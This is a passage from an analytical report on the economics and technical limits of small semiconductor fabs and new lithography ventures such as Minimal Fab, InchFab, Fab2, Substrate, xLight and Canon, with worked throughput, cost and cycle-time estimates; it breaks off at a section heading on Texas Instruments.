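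Minimal Fab's developers had developed about 50 types of tool by 2020. According to Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*, the company offers complete installations for an initial investment of a few hundred million to several billion yen. It also makes prototypes for customers in its own laboratory. Hundred Semiconductors started in December 2022 to do contract prototyping with AIST technology, according to Asahi Kasei's *ARC Watching* (2023).

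Progress towards working circuits was steady:

| Year | What engineers made | How they made it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A moving cantilever, a basic part of many sensors | Mostly on conventional tools, in about three months |
| 2013 | A p-type transistor | Entirely on Minimal Fab tools |
| 2015 | A CMOS device, which pairs two types of transistor as almost all modern logic does | About 80 steps, entirely on Minimal Fab tools |
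| 2019 | An integrated circuit with about 1,000 transistors | AIST's standard process, with two layers of aluminium wiring |
| 2021 | Another circuit with about 1,000 transistors | The same process, on Yokogawa's tools |

In *A MOSFET Fabrication Using a Maskless Lithography System in Clean-Localized Environment* (2015), Khumpuang and Hara made transistors with gates as short as 1 µm (1,000 nm). They used Minimal Fab tools for lithography and conventional equipment for other steps. Four years later, AIST and Japan's space agency, JAXA, made the first Minimal Fab integrated circuit. It contained a four-bit shift register, which stores a short string of ones and zeros and passes it along. According to JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019), a JAXA circuit engineer operated the tools, which needed no special skills.

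For its 2021 circuit, Yokogawa took AIST's process, adjusted it for its own laboratory and confirmed after packaging that all of the roughly 1,000 transistors worked. Identical cabinets and electronic recipes, with some further tuning, were therefore enough to move the process between sites.

These circuits are still very simple. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and a leading AI processor has more than 100 billion. Hara's 2020 overview and Yokogawa's sales page describe nothing larger than the 1,000-transistor circuits. NEDO's *Development of Practical Semiconductor-Device Manufacturing Systems* reports yields of 100% for p-type transistors and 86% for MEMS, microscopic mechanical devices such as pressure sensors. Those yields are good for small devices, but a large processor made on the same line would have a far lower yield.

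### Short cycle times, very little silicon

Suzuki repeats claims from the magazine Nikkei Business that, for an order of 10,000 chips, Minimal Fab would cut the cost per unit of chip area to one-eighth of a megafab's and deliver in one to three days instead of one to six months.

The delivery time is plausible for a small number of simple chips. Hara reports that a Minimal Fab completes at least 20 steps in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes. At that pace, an 80-step process takes four working days, or 32 hours if the line runs around the clock. No one has run a 1,000-step process on these tools, but if a Minimal Fab could keep up its pace for that long, a wafer would finish in 17 days. A leading-edge fab, which averages roughly ten steps a day, takes three or four months.

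The claims about output are much harder to reconcile with the measurements. Nanoindustry quotes Hara as saying that a Minimal Fab can process about 10,000 wafers a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so his figure appears to be based on a line that meets the one-minute target and never stops. AIST's line at Tsukuba, with 30 tools for the main processing steps, handled 5,000 wafers in a year. The combined area of those wafers was less than that of nine 300 mm wafers. Hara notes that electricity for the tools and air conditioning cost only ¥200,000 that year, but the line processed so little silicon that the small bill doesn't show it is efficient.

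The output of a larger line can be estimated from its tool times. If n tools each work h hours a month, and a wafer needs s steps that take t minutes each, then the number of wafers finished in a month is

W = (n × h × 60) ÷ (s × t)

Hara told Nanoindustry that a versatile package for commercial production has about 50 tools. With 500 working hours a month, 80 steps and 24 minutes a step, the line finishes about 780 wafers a month. Their total area is 960 cm², the same as 1.4 wafers of 300 mm. For Tsukuba's 30 tools, the same calculation gives 470 a month, and the laboratory handled about 420. The close match is partly luck, since a research laboratory probably runs shorter hours and doesn't take every wafer through 80 steps. The calculation also holds only if all the tools are equally busy, which a slow furnace would prevent. But the 24 minutes include carrying the wafer between tools, so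 an automated line with many wafers in progress could do better.

The next table converts this to capital per square centimetre of monthly output. Hara wrote in 2020 that the investment was still about one-hundredth of a megafab's, and that mass-producing the tools would reduce it to one-thousandth. Using Suzuki's figures, those fractions come to ¥5 billion and ¥500 million, very roughly $50 million and $5 million at the exchange rates of the time. The last row uses Creative Strategies' estimate for 50,000 wafer starts a month at 2 nm as a comparison.

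| Line | Capital | Output a month | Capital per cm² a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Fab, 2020 cost and 24-minute steps | $50 million | 960 cm² | $52,000 |
| Minimal Fab, target cost and 24-minute steps | $5 million | 960 cm² | $5,200 |
| Minimal Fab, target cost and one-minute steps | $5 million | 23,000 cm² | $220 |
| 2 nm fab with 50,000 starts | $29 billion | 35 million cm² | $820 |

At its 2020 cost and pace, Minimal Fab needs over 60 times as much capital as the large fab for the same area of silicon. This understates the gap, because the large fab's wafers go through more than ten times as many steps and come out with much finer circuits. Hara's claim that investment per unit of area doesn't change is roughly right if the tools reach both the target price and the one-minute target, but Suzuki's furnace alone was 60 times too slow. Matching even 2,000 wafer starts a month on 300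 mm wafers would take nearly 1,500 Minimal Fab lines, with about 74,000 tools in total.

By the same arithmetic, the claim about 10,000 chips depends on chip size. If each chip measures 1 mm², about 80 fit on a wafer, and a 50-tool line needs around five days to fill the order. If each chip takes up most of a wafer, the order takes more than a year.

The one-eighth cost figure also depends on what a small customer would otherwise pay. Conventional fabs can make small orders cheaper by putting many customers' designs on the same masks and wafers. wafer.space's *Budget silicon manufacturing* advertised 1,000 custom chips for $2,000 on a shared run in late 2026. Customers have to use a standard process and meet the run's deadline. Minimal Fab is more attractive to someone who wants an unusual material or needs to change a design within the week, but for ordinary circuits, shared wafers may well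 have removed most of its cost advantage.

Cheap automation would help Minimal Fab more than it would help a gigafab. Hara told Nanoindustry that staff salaries are the main cost of running a Minimal Fab, whereas production workers' wages are a negligible part of a gigafab's costs. Automation would not make oxide layers grow faster, but robots could carry the shuttles day and night, and automated factories could build the tools in large numbers, which is Hara's condition for reaching the target price.

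### InchFab's larger wafer

InchFab, an American company, started from nearly the same idea but later moved to larger wafers. It grew out of a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build a set of tools for one-inch wafers for less than $1 million in total. MIT ILP's *Development of a Tabletop Fabrication Platform for MEMS Research, Development and Production* (2018) presents this project as a way around the cost of a billion-dollar fab. Mitchell Hsing, a co-founder and the chief executive, explained the change of size in an IEEE Spectrum interview, which TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'* summarises. One inch matched the area that a standard lithography machine exposes at once, but few suppliers sell one-inch wafers, so the team had to cut them from larger ones. InchFab moved to two inches and then settled on four.

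A four-inch wafer has 64 times the area of Hara's half-inch wafer, and InchFab's lines cost $5–15 million, which is within the range of Minimal Fab prices. If a $10 million line finished 780 four-inch wafers a month, the rate estimated above for Minimal Fab, it would need only about $160 of capital per square centimetre of monthly output. InchFab's real throughput could be quite different, and its processes are far simpler than leading-edge ones. Still, the calculation suggests that much of Minimal Fab's poor capital productivity comes from the half-inch wafer rather than from small tools as such. Hsing maintains that utilisation and capital efficiency matter more than wafer size, and that InchFab can often match the prices of a foundry using eight-inch wafers.

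InchFab uses a small cleanroom, with modules about the size of shipping containers. A full line occupies about 100 square metres, according to SEMI's *How Democratizing Fab Enables Rapid Innovation*. ISIG's *Mitchell Hsing, Ph.D* gives a delivery time of as little as six months. This is the company's own figure and probably a best case, but even twice that would be far less than the time needed to build a conventional fab. SEMI adds that customers can go from a concept to a wafer ready for testing within days or weeks.

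InchFab first used its tools to make devices for customers. It began offering complete fabs in 2025, according to ISES, an industry events organiser. Its customers work on medical devices, sensors, aerospace, defence, photonics and chips made from materials other than silicon. They typically want small volumes and processes tailored to their product. InchFab also sells to universities, start-ups and countries that want to train engineers before they have a large fab.

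Hsing says lithography is the main limitation. An electron beam could draw very small features but would write too slowly for large volumes, and faster machines that can print fine patterns aren't available in small, cheap versions. InchFab has made deposition, etching and cleaning tools much smaller, but it has not solved lithography, the step that matters most for advanced processors.

### Cubefabs

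Nanotronics, a New York company that makes inspection equipment, has proposed a larger modular plant called a Cubefab, mainly for power devices, which control electric current in equipment such as chargers and motor drives. According to Slashdot, workers would preassemble most of the plant, pack it flat and ship it in containers. A customer could start with one fab on one acre and expand to four on six acres. Software would monitor and adjust the process, so the plant would need fewer workers.

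In 2023, Nanotronics said it could build each Cubefab in under a year and hoped to start on a prototype in New York or Kuwait by the end of 2023. *The CEO building the 'Ikea of factories' wants to democratize semiconductor production* (Varanasi, 2025) quotes chief executive Matthew Putman on his vision of regions making the chips they need locally. Tom's Hardware's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities* reports that the expected buyers are universities and large businesses that want to make chips on site, and that Cubefabs won't make computer or graphics processors any time soon. The one-year schedule is only a plan, so it adds little to the evidence from Minimal Fab and InchFab.

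### Who wants a very small fab

Hara saw factories that made chips with large features or in small numbers as potential buyers. He told Nanoindustry that more than 40 production sites in Europe still used four-inch wafers, that many companies made devices with features of 1 µm or larger, and that a fifth of American factories processed no more than 100 wafers a year. Some of their products sold for hundreds or thousands of dollars each. Such factories could move to Minimal Fab without needing finer lithography or much more output.

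Demand from such buyers seems to have been weak. NEDO, Japan's public agency for energy and industrial research, says a company with its own Minimal Fab has trouble keeping it busy, and that costs must fall further before the system is commercially viable. Operators are therefore grouping the tools at shared sites, with software that lets customers monitor production remotely. Hara saw the same problem of idle equipment in megafabs. METI's Kyushu bureau had already looked for more customers, publishing a study of market needs and sales channels for Minimal Fab in 2021.

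The newest Minimal Fab product is mobileFab, a small teaching laboratory for lithography that travels by truck. The Minimal Fab Promotion Organization plans to show it for the first time at SEMICON Japan, a trade show in Tokyo, on 9–11 December 2026. GeekRadar's *Japan's mobileFab puts a chipmaking lesson on a truck* (2026) describes a container with three tools that coat a wafer, expose it and develop the pattern. The demonstration takes 15–20 minutes. AIST can make the transistors beforehand in a fixed laboratory, and students then add the wiring and test whether their circuit works. A college in Kumamoto already teaches this way. The organisers hope to start touring around April 2027. *Japan is packing chipmaking labs into trucks* (Amir, 2026) presents the truck as a response to a shortage of 43,000 workers in Japan's chip industry.

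The teaching truck and NEDO's account of underused tools suggest that Minimal Fab's most reliable users are people who need to learn, experiment or make a handful of devices. The truck alone doesn't prove that nobody wants Minimal Fab for production, since Japan has good reasons to pay for training. But chip demand is very strong in late 2026, and a design that could add useful capacity quickly would be easy to sell.

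Proponents can reply that Minimal Fab was never meant for high volume. JAXA needs very few copies of each chip, so a line that makes them in days is useful to it even if a year's output would fit on a few large wafers. Hara expected Minimal Fab to cut the time needed to develop a commercial device from about three years to six months. He also valued that it lets researchers invent a process, build the tool for it and make a working device without a large company's backing. His group at AIST developed about 30 types of tool and ran the line with six permanent researchers and 15 technical staff.

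This is a good defence of Minimal Fab as a research and prototyping system, but its developers sometimes promised more. Hara told Nanoindustry that users could expand capacity almost without limit by adding lines, and the developers predicted that half-inch and 12-inch wafers would eventually split the market about equally.

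## The case for new lithography and factory-built fabs

Several start-ups begin with lithography, the step that InchFab hasn't managed to shrink. They argue that fabs are large because their tools are expensive and complicated. A standard EUV scanner costs about $235 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators*, and a newer High-NA scanner, which prints finer patterns, costs about $380 million. A company that buys one needs a lot of other equipment to use it fully. Simpler and cheaper machines could make fabs smaller, cheaper and more numerous.

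Proponents also argue that existing chipmakers haven't done this because they avoid changing anything that works when so much revenue is at stake. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, estimate that one EUV scanner can produce more than $650 million worth of finished wafers a year, though many other tools and costs go into those wafers. For example, many chipmakers still light their lithography areas yellow to protect the resist, although they admit that ordinary light no longer poses any risk to it.

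### Fab2's factory for fabs

Jim Keller, a well-known processor designer, and Sam Zeloof, who made chips in his parents' garage as a teenager, founded Atomic Semi in 2022. The company has since renamed itself Fab2 and moved from California to Texas. It is building what it calls a "fab fab", a factory that mass-produces small fabs and the tools inside them. *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Fab2 designs and builds every tool itself, including the pumps, valves and gas lines. The company also offers design software that runs in a web browser.

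The fab fab occupies 30,000 square feet in Lockhart, Texas. Fab2's headquarters in Austin has 120,000 square feet for research and production, and the company has kept its original 25,000-square-foot site in San Francisco. It had about 84 employees in May 2026, and Built In Austin's *Fab2* lists 105. In 2023 it raised a reported $15 million, about 6% of the price of one EUV scanner, in a round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund that valued the company at about $100 million.

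Keller's technical argument is for smaller machines. Xebec, a user of the SemiWiki forum, paraphrased an interview in which Keller contrasted machines that move 50 kg around at over 100 mph with smaller ones that print individual chips. The physics partly supports him. A moving stage that is ten times smaller in every dimension has a thousandth of the mass and needs much smaller motors. Heat also causes smaller errors in a smaller piece of silicon. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree, so warming by a hundredth of a degree stretches a 300 mm wafer by almost 8 nm and a 30 mm piece by less than 1 nm. A scanner can measure and correct much of this stretching, but a small machine has less to correct.

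Fab2 chose direct-write electron-beam lithography, which suits designs that change often. The method is slow, however. Tom's Hardware says one patterning step on a small chip can take far longer than an EUV scanner needs for an entire 300 mm wafer, and considers the method suitable only for prototypes and small volumes.

Zeloof's garage chips are the main evidence that the idea works. He printed features down to about 300 nm, and in 2021 he made a circuit with around 1,200 transistors, which is close to the best circuits from Minimal Fab, a national research programme. He worked alone with second-hand equipment, so simple chips clearly don't require a large organisation. But he used light from a modified projector, so his chips don't test Fab2's electron-beam machine, and AI processors need features more than ten times finer than his.

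Building everything in-house could shorten lead time. Fab2 would not have to wait for another company's scarcest tools, and its engineers could design all the tools to fit together. But about a hundred people have to reproduce work that the rest of the industry divides among many specialised suppliers. A fault in a home-made valve could also delay every fab that uses it.

### What the newcomers would replace

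An EUV scanner makes light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Each droplet becomes a hot plasma that emits 13.5 nm light in all directions. Mirrors collect some of the light and direct it onto a reflective photomask, and more mirrors project a reduced image of the mask onto the wafer. Air absorbs EUV light, so all this happens in a vacuum.

The smallest feature that such a machine can print is roughly

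CD = k × λ ÷ NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the mirrors focus on the wafer, and k depends on the pattern and process. With k at 0.3 and a standard scanner's NA of 0.33, the result is about 12 nm. Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns, or the same pattern with a smaller NA. At 4 nm, for example, an NA of only 0.1 would be enough for 12 nm features.

The newcomers differ in how much of this system they want to replace. xLight would supply a new light source for existing scanners. Canon sells a different kind of printing machine, and Lace and Inversion are developing others. Chipmakers could use these machines alongside ordinary tools. Substrate and Fab2 want to build whole fabs around their own machines. A new light source leaves the scanner and the rest of the fab in place, so it can raise output but can't make a fab smaller. A cheaper printing machine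 or a redesigned fab could both raise output and make a fab smaller.

### xLight and Inversion: light from accelerators

xLight, a Californian company chaired by former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, is developing a free-electron laser. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light, and magnets of alternating polarity make them swerve from side to side and emit intense light. xLight plans to build each laser outside the fab and feed up to 16 scanners with it.

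NIST (2026) announced on 2 June that the US government had awarded xLight $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York. According to NIST's earlier announcement, xLight plans to start using the prototype in 2028 and to demonstrate it on current EUV scanners. Later in June, Dina (2026) reported in *xLight EUV bet* that the company was in talks to raise another $350 million. xLight also needs ASML's cooperation to connect its laser to ASML's machines, and Liang (2026) reports in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal* that xLight hopes for an agreement.

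xLight promises four times the power of current sources and half the cost per wafer, according to TechIntelPro's *xLight secures $40M Series B to advance EUV laser technology* (2025). Four times the light would not give four times the wafers, because a scanner spends part of its time moving and aligning them. If exposure takes a fraction f of the time and the light becomes m times brighter, output rises by a factor of

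1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ m)

With f at one half and m at four, output rises by 60%. Patel and colleagues expect a limited improvement like this because stage speed and mirror heating would become the next constraints. ASML is also improving its own source, and van Gerven (2025) reports in *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source* that the company's roadmap reaches more than 1,000 watts.

A 60% gain on 16 scanners would still be equivalent to adding nearly ten more, worth over $2 billion at current prices, without a new building. The fab's other tools would have to be able to handle the extra wafers. But in the earlier worked example, 16 scanners serve a fab with about 48,000 wafer starts a month. A small fab could not use such a laser's full output, and a laser that failed would stop every scanner connected to it. If xLight succeeds, it will strengthen the case for very large fabs.

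Inversion Semiconductor, in San Francisco, wants to make the accelerator much smaller. A powerful laser turns a gas into plasma. Electrons then swing back and forth in a magnetic structure, emitting light with a wavelength close to that of X-rays. 凤凰网's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026) reports that the company hopes to make chip production 15 times faster. It has raised $500,000 from investors and shares a $750,000 government award with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laser is still about 30 metres long, and Inversion says it is years away from a test lithography machine.

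Inversion says its source would produce 500 million pulses a second, 10,000 times as many as ASML's. That comparison is not very informative on its own, because a source's power is its pulse rate multiplied by the energy in each pulse. If each of Inversion's pulses had a ten-thousandth of the energy of one of ASML's, the two sources would have the same power.

Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that a Chinese start-up has demonstrated a 15-watt EUV light source. That is less than 2% of the power on ASML's roadmap, and the outlet considers the light source years from usable.

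### Substrate's X-ray fab

Substrate has the most ambitious plan for advanced chips. The company came out of secrecy in October 2025 with about $100 million in funding and a $1 billion valuation, according to TechInsights. It plans to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator and to use its machines only in its own American fabs. Substrate says that by 2030 a leading-edge fab will cost about $50 billion and an advanced wafer could cost $100,000, while its own wafers will cost closer to $10,000.

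In Substrate's brief description of its machine, magnets wiggle fast electrons to produce bright X-ray pulses, and very smooth mirrors direct the pulses to the wafer. Tom's Hardware infers wavelengths of 1–10 nm and mirrors that reflect the light at shallow angles, since almost every material absorbs X-rays that strike it head-on. It also notes that Substrate does not mention a photomask in its description. If the machine has none, it would be orders of magnitude too slow for mass production.

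Substrate's machine would simplify a fab mainly by eliminating multipatterning. When one exposure can't print lines close enough together, chipmakers split the pattern across several exposures or use extra deposition and etching steps to multiply the lines. Substrate says its machine can print every layer of a 2 nm process in one exposure. That would reduce the number of steps and tools and shorten the cycle time, so it could help with speed as well as cost.

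Substrate has published images of 12 nm features with 13 nm gaps between line ends, and of small holes spaced 30 nm centre to centre. Patel and colleagues consider this resolution comparable to High-NA EUV. But the lines in the image repeat every 36 nm, and the most advanced processes will need 20–22 nm. It isn't clear whether Substrate was trying to print them as closely as possible. Substrate says its overlay, the error in aligning one layer with another, is at most 1.6 nm. ASML achieves about 0.9 nm even when different machines print the two layers, a harder test that Substrate may not have attempted.

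Opinions of the evidence vary widely. Patel and colleagues report that outside contacts consider the machine genuine. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, although they say the people who wrote the technical analysis had no access to Substrate's confidential information. According to Slashdot, Reuters could not verify the company's claims, and experts found the images impressive but doubted that Substrate could print as accurately over much larger areas at high speed. Fox Chapel Research likened the venture to a fraud, according to Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized*.

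The evidence for the cost claims is weaker than the images. Patel and colleagues modelled a 5 nm-class process under the most favourable assumptions and found a 25% saving. That is valuable, but only half the 50% reduction that Substrate has also promised and far short of a tenfold one. Better lithography does not make the other steps cheaper.

X-rays also bring a problem with random variation. The number of photons that land on a feature is

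N = dose × area ÷ energy per photon

and it varies randomly by a fraction of about 1 ÷ √N. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a square 12 nm wide receives about 2,900 EUV photons, with a variation of 1.8%. Light with a wavelength of 6.5 nm carries twice the energy per photon, so the square receives about 1,400 photons and the variation rises to 2.7%. The resist absorbs only some of them, which makes the true variation larger. Because a chip has billions of features, even rare extremes leave some holes unopened or some lines touching. Doubling the dose would restore the original variation, but exposure would take twice as long with the same source.

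It is also unclear whether Substrate's approach would allow small fabs. Tom's Hardware describes the goal as compact, low-cost machines, while Patel and colleagues describe a light source on the scale of an entire fab. A source that big would have to supply many machines to pay for itself, which would again favour a large site.

### Stamping patterns and printing with atoms

A nanoimprint lithography machine puts droplets of liquid resist on the wafer, presses a patterned template into them, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. It needs no short-wavelength light source or projection mirrors. Its resolution depends on how finely the template's maker can carve the pattern.

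Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine for advanced chips in 2023. The company claims the machine can print 14 nm lines, and its chief executive said at the time that it would cost about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner. Canon's engineers have reported overlay of a few nanometres and about 100 wafers an hour from a machine with four printing stations. If those figures hold in a working fab, Canon has the strongest case among the newcomers on throughput per dollar. The main risk is that a particle caught under the template during contact can damage it, and the machine then repeats the defect in every field it prints until someone replaces the template. Memory chips tolerate such defects better than processors because they contain many identical cells, including spares.

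Prinano, a Chinese start-up, uses nanoimprint to make photonic chips, which process light. *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* (Uko, 2026) reports that the company has produced 8-inch wafers and claims to cut costs by 90%. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) notes continuing debate over nanoimprint's production volumes and yields, and over its value for other kinds of chip.

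Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company that grew out of research at the University of Bergen, wants to print chip patterns with a beam of helium atoms. Atoms behave partly like waves, and at ordinary temperatures helium's wavelength is below 0.1 nm, more than a hundred times shorter than that of EUV light, so diffraction would hardly limit the resolution. The atoms have no charge, so they don't push each other apart as electrons do. Each atom carries extra energy that it releases at the surface of the resist, without penetrating to the transistors below.

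Solid material stops helium atoms, so Lace's mask has to be a thin membrane with holes in it. The researchers calculate an arrangement of holes that makes the atomic waves combine into the desired pattern on the wafer. This approach would avoid EUV's light source and mirrors but would need an intense atom beam and a very precise mask. At this scale, the resist and the alignment of layers would probably limit the result long before the wavelength did.

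### Resolution is only one of four tests

A production machine has to print small features, align them, work quickly and leave few defects, all at once. The table compares the newcomers with a standard EUV scanner. A dash means the announcements and press reports above don't give the figure.

| Machine | Finest features | Overlay | Wafers an hour | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's NXE:3800E | 13–16 nm, in production | 0.9 nm, between machines | About 220, ASML's rating | Low enough for volume production |
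| xLight's source on an ASML scanner | Same as the scanner | Same as the scanner | — (company claims four times the light power) | — |
| Substrate | 12 nm, company images | Up to 1.6 nm, company claim | — | — |
| Canon | 14 nm, company claim | A few nm, company claim | About 100, company claim | — |
| Inversion | — | — | — (company hopes for 15 times faster production) | — |
| Lace | — | — | — | — |
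| Fab2 | About 300 nm, Zeloof's garage work | — | — | — |

Every figure for a newcomer comes from the company or its founder. The most important missing figures are in the last column. The yield formula given earlier adds up fatal defects over every critical layer the machine prints. For an AI chip of 8 cm² with 20 such layers, a 50% yield allows no more than 0.0043 fatal defects per square centimetre on each layer, or about three on a whole 300 mm wafer. Spare circuits relax the limit somewhat. An image a few hundred nanometres wide can't show whether a machine meets this limit, because there might be only one defect in more than 200 square centimetres.

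### How long EUV took

EUV lithography took more than 30 years to get from its first sharp images to mass production. Researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT showed those images in the mid-1980s. ASML delivered an alpha demonstration machine in 2006 and its first pre-production system in 2010. Chipmakers began mass production in 2018, 12 years after the first demonstration machine.

Much of the delay came from the light source. Early machines could print fine patterns, but so little light reached the wafer that they processed only a few wafers an hour. ASML bought Cymer, the American firm that had begun developing the tin source, to speed up the work. Engineers also had to develop better resists, make nearly defect-free masks and keep tin off the mirrors.

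X-ray lithography has an even longer history. According to Patel and colleagues, MIT researchers made the first working devices with it in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. It never reached volume production, partly because ordinary optical lithography kept improving and chipmakers didn't need X-rays.

Substrate's machine is perhaps as far along as EUV was in 2006. At EUV's pace, it would reach mass production in 2037, and at twice that pace in 2031. Patel and colleagues' best case would end in late 2029, after two years to mature the process, one for customers' designs and one to increase volume. Substrate hopes customers will finish their first designs by 2028.

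A new entrant may develop a lithography machine faster than the industry developed EUV. Scientists have used accelerators as X-ray sources for decades, and Substrate built its demonstration machine in two or three years. Work on EUV also gave the industry better vacuum systems, mirrors and measuring equipment. A company with its own fab can begin with a process that suits its machine, instead of having to satisfy several demanding customers. Automated research could shorten the time needed to design each version. But X-ray machines still lack suitable resists, durable masks and mass-produced mirrors, and engineers can find many faults only by printing large numbers of wafers.

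Even in the best case, Substrate's first fab would take about four years, the same as a new conventional leading-edge fab. Any speed advantage would come later, from copying a process and a machine that already worked.

### How slow can a cheap machine be?

Proponents can reply that a new machine doesn't have to match EUV's speed if it costs much less. The NXE:3800E, an EUV machine, costs $235 million and prints about 220 wafers an hour, or 0.94 wafers an hour per million dollars. A cheaper machine with the same ratio, working life and yield would have the same purchase cost per wafer.

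Patel and colleagues put the cost of Substrate's machine in the region of $40 million, as an order of magnitude. It would then need to print about 37 wafers an hour, or 17% of the scanner's rate. But every lithography machine also needs floor space, maintenance and a linked tool that coats and develops the resist. If these cost an amount F per machine, a newcomer with price P and speed r breaks even with a scanner of price P₀ and speed r₀ when

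r = r₀ × (P + F) ÷ (P₀ + F)

The table uses an illustrative value of $20 million for F. Its last column halves the required speed for a machine that prints in one exposure what the scanner prints in two. That column leaves out the savings from skipping the extra etching and deposition.

| Price of new machine | Wafers an hour to break even, price alone | With $20 million of other costs | Also replacing two exposures with one |
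|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 94 | 104 | 52 |
| $40 million | 37 | 52 | 26 |
| $10 million | 9 | 26 | 13 |
| $1 million | 0.9 | 18 | 9 |

A $40 million machine that replaced double patterning could therefore run at about an eighth of the scanner's speed and still break even. If ASML had no more scanners to sell, chipmakers might accept an even slower machine. This is a strong argument for trying cheaper machines, but making them very cheap gains little unless the equipment around them becomes cheap too. If other costs are $20 million, cutting the machine's price from $10 million to $1 million lowers the break-even speed only from 26 wafers an hour to 18.

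Defects also change the break-even point. If the new machine halves the yield, it has to print twice as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips, and the fab must pay for all the other steps on the extra wafers.

The same rule sets a target for Fab2. At 60 large AI chips to a wafer, 0.94 wafers an hour is about 56 chips an hour. To compete on price alone, a $1 million electron-beam machine would have to pattern one layer of a large chip every 64 seconds, and a $100,000 machine would have almost 11 minutes. SecureFoundry, a newer company in Fort Worth, Texas, says that its 65,000-beam machine patterned a 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes, equivalent to 0.44 of a 300 mm wafer an hour. At that speed, the machine would have to cost less than half a million dollars to compete on price. It probably costs far more, though customers who want prototypes or small batches may pay extra to avoid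 buying masks.

Cheaper lithography alone would not make small fabs competitive. In the earlier example with more than 60 types of tool and 2,000 wafer starts a month, the tools cost $602 million, including $200 million for the EUV scanner. Four $40 million machines, each running at a sixth of the scanner's speed, could do the same work for $160 million, lowering the total by only 7%. Even free lithography would leave the capital cost per wafer 70% higher than in the largest fab. Substrate plans to buy standard equipment wherever a suitable version exists, so its fabs would still need to be fairly large to use that equipment well. Fab2's plan to make every tool cheaper addresses more of the cost, but Fab2 is much further from printing the features that AI chips need.

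## The case for lines designed for speed: single-wafer mini-fabs, Rapidus and Terafab

Cheaper lithography would lower the cost of a fab, but a wafer would still spend months inside it. Other engineers want to shorten that time. They argue that a line's size matters less than how quickly it turns a blank wafer into a tested chip, because engineers improving a new process wait that long for many of their results. A fast line can be small, like one Texas Instruments (TI) built in the early 1990s, or of moderate size, like the fab of the Japanese start-up Rapidus. Elon Musk's Terafab, which also relies on a short loop between design and testing, would be the largest building in the world.

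### Why wafers wait

Much of the waiting comes from moving wafers in groups, because no wafer in a pod can move on until the tool has processed them all. If every tool took two minutes per wafer, a full pod of 25 would need 50 minutes at each step. Over 1,000 steps, each wafer would spend 35 days at the tools, including only 33 hours of processing. Real tools often process several wafers at once, so the actual gap is smaller.

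Furnaces combine wafers into larger groups. *Analyzing the furnace area* (van Driel and Sluijk, 1997) compared furnaces that hold 100 and 150 wafers. Running only full loads gave the lowest cost and the longest cycle time. A full furnace also releases four to six pods at once, which then queue for the next tool.

The earlier queue formula assumed a random flow of wafers. An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman extends it to smoother or more uneven flows and puts the average wait, measured in processing times, at

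wait = V × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is utilisation and V measures how much arrivals and processing times vary. V is 1 for a random flow and 0 for a perfectly regular one. A fab can therefore shorten its queues without leaving tools idle if it smooths the flow, for example by breaking up large batches.

Much of the time a wafer spends in a fab can be waiting, as Samsung's memory fabs show. Robert Leachman, an engineer who worked on cycle time there, told Semiconductor Digest that it fell from 80 days or more to about 30, and that a wafer would need 19–21 days with no waiting. Samsung cut the time mainly through better scheduling and maintenance planning, and training for over 3,000 people. Leachman's team calculated that the faster cycle added $954 million to memory sales, in a business with $22 billion of annual revenue. Memory prices usually fall from month to month, so chips that leave the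 fab sooner sell for more.

### Little's law and faster correction

The earlier count of unfinished wafers on a fab's floor used Little's law, which holds for any line running at a steady rate:

work in progress = output rate × cycle time

Rapidus plans to make 25,000 wafers a month, or about 820 a day. According to van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025), the company puts the typical cycle time for 2 nm chips at 120 days and promises 50. At that output, the line would hold about 98,000 unfinished wafers with a 120-day cycle and 41,000 with a 50-day cycle. The direct advantage of the shorter cycle is that the first wafers would come out 70 days sooner.

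It also limits the damage from mistakes. If a tool near the start of the line develops a fault that only the final electrical test reveals, nearly every wafer in progress will have gone through that tool by the time the first bad wafer reaches the test. Fabs inspect wafers along the way and seldom lose that many, but a line with 41,000 wafers in progress has less than half as many at risk.

Single-wafer tools also speed up experiments. An engineer who wants to try five temperatures in a furnace needs five runs, each lasting hours. A single-wafer tool can give every wafer in a pod a different recipe. In a statement quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Rapidus rising*, Rapidus describes adjusting the process for one wafer, inspecting it and then applying the change to later wafers.

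To estimate roughly how much this could shorten the yield ramp, suppose each pass through the line lets engineers remove a third of the remaining defects. Cutting the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 per square centimetre then takes four passes and raises the yield of a large AI chip from under 2% to 45%. Each pass takes the cycle time plus the time engineers need to find the causes of defects and change recipes.

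| Cycle time | Four passes with 30 days of analysis each | Four passes with 5 days of analysis each |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 600 days | 500 days |
| 50 days | 320 days | 220 days |
| 15 days | 180 days | 80 days |

Real ramps are shorter than the top row shows because engineers overlap the passes and test groups of steps separately. But on a fast line, analysis takes up most of the remaining time, so a fast line and automated fault-finding would each make the other more valuable.

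### Texas Instruments' three-day line

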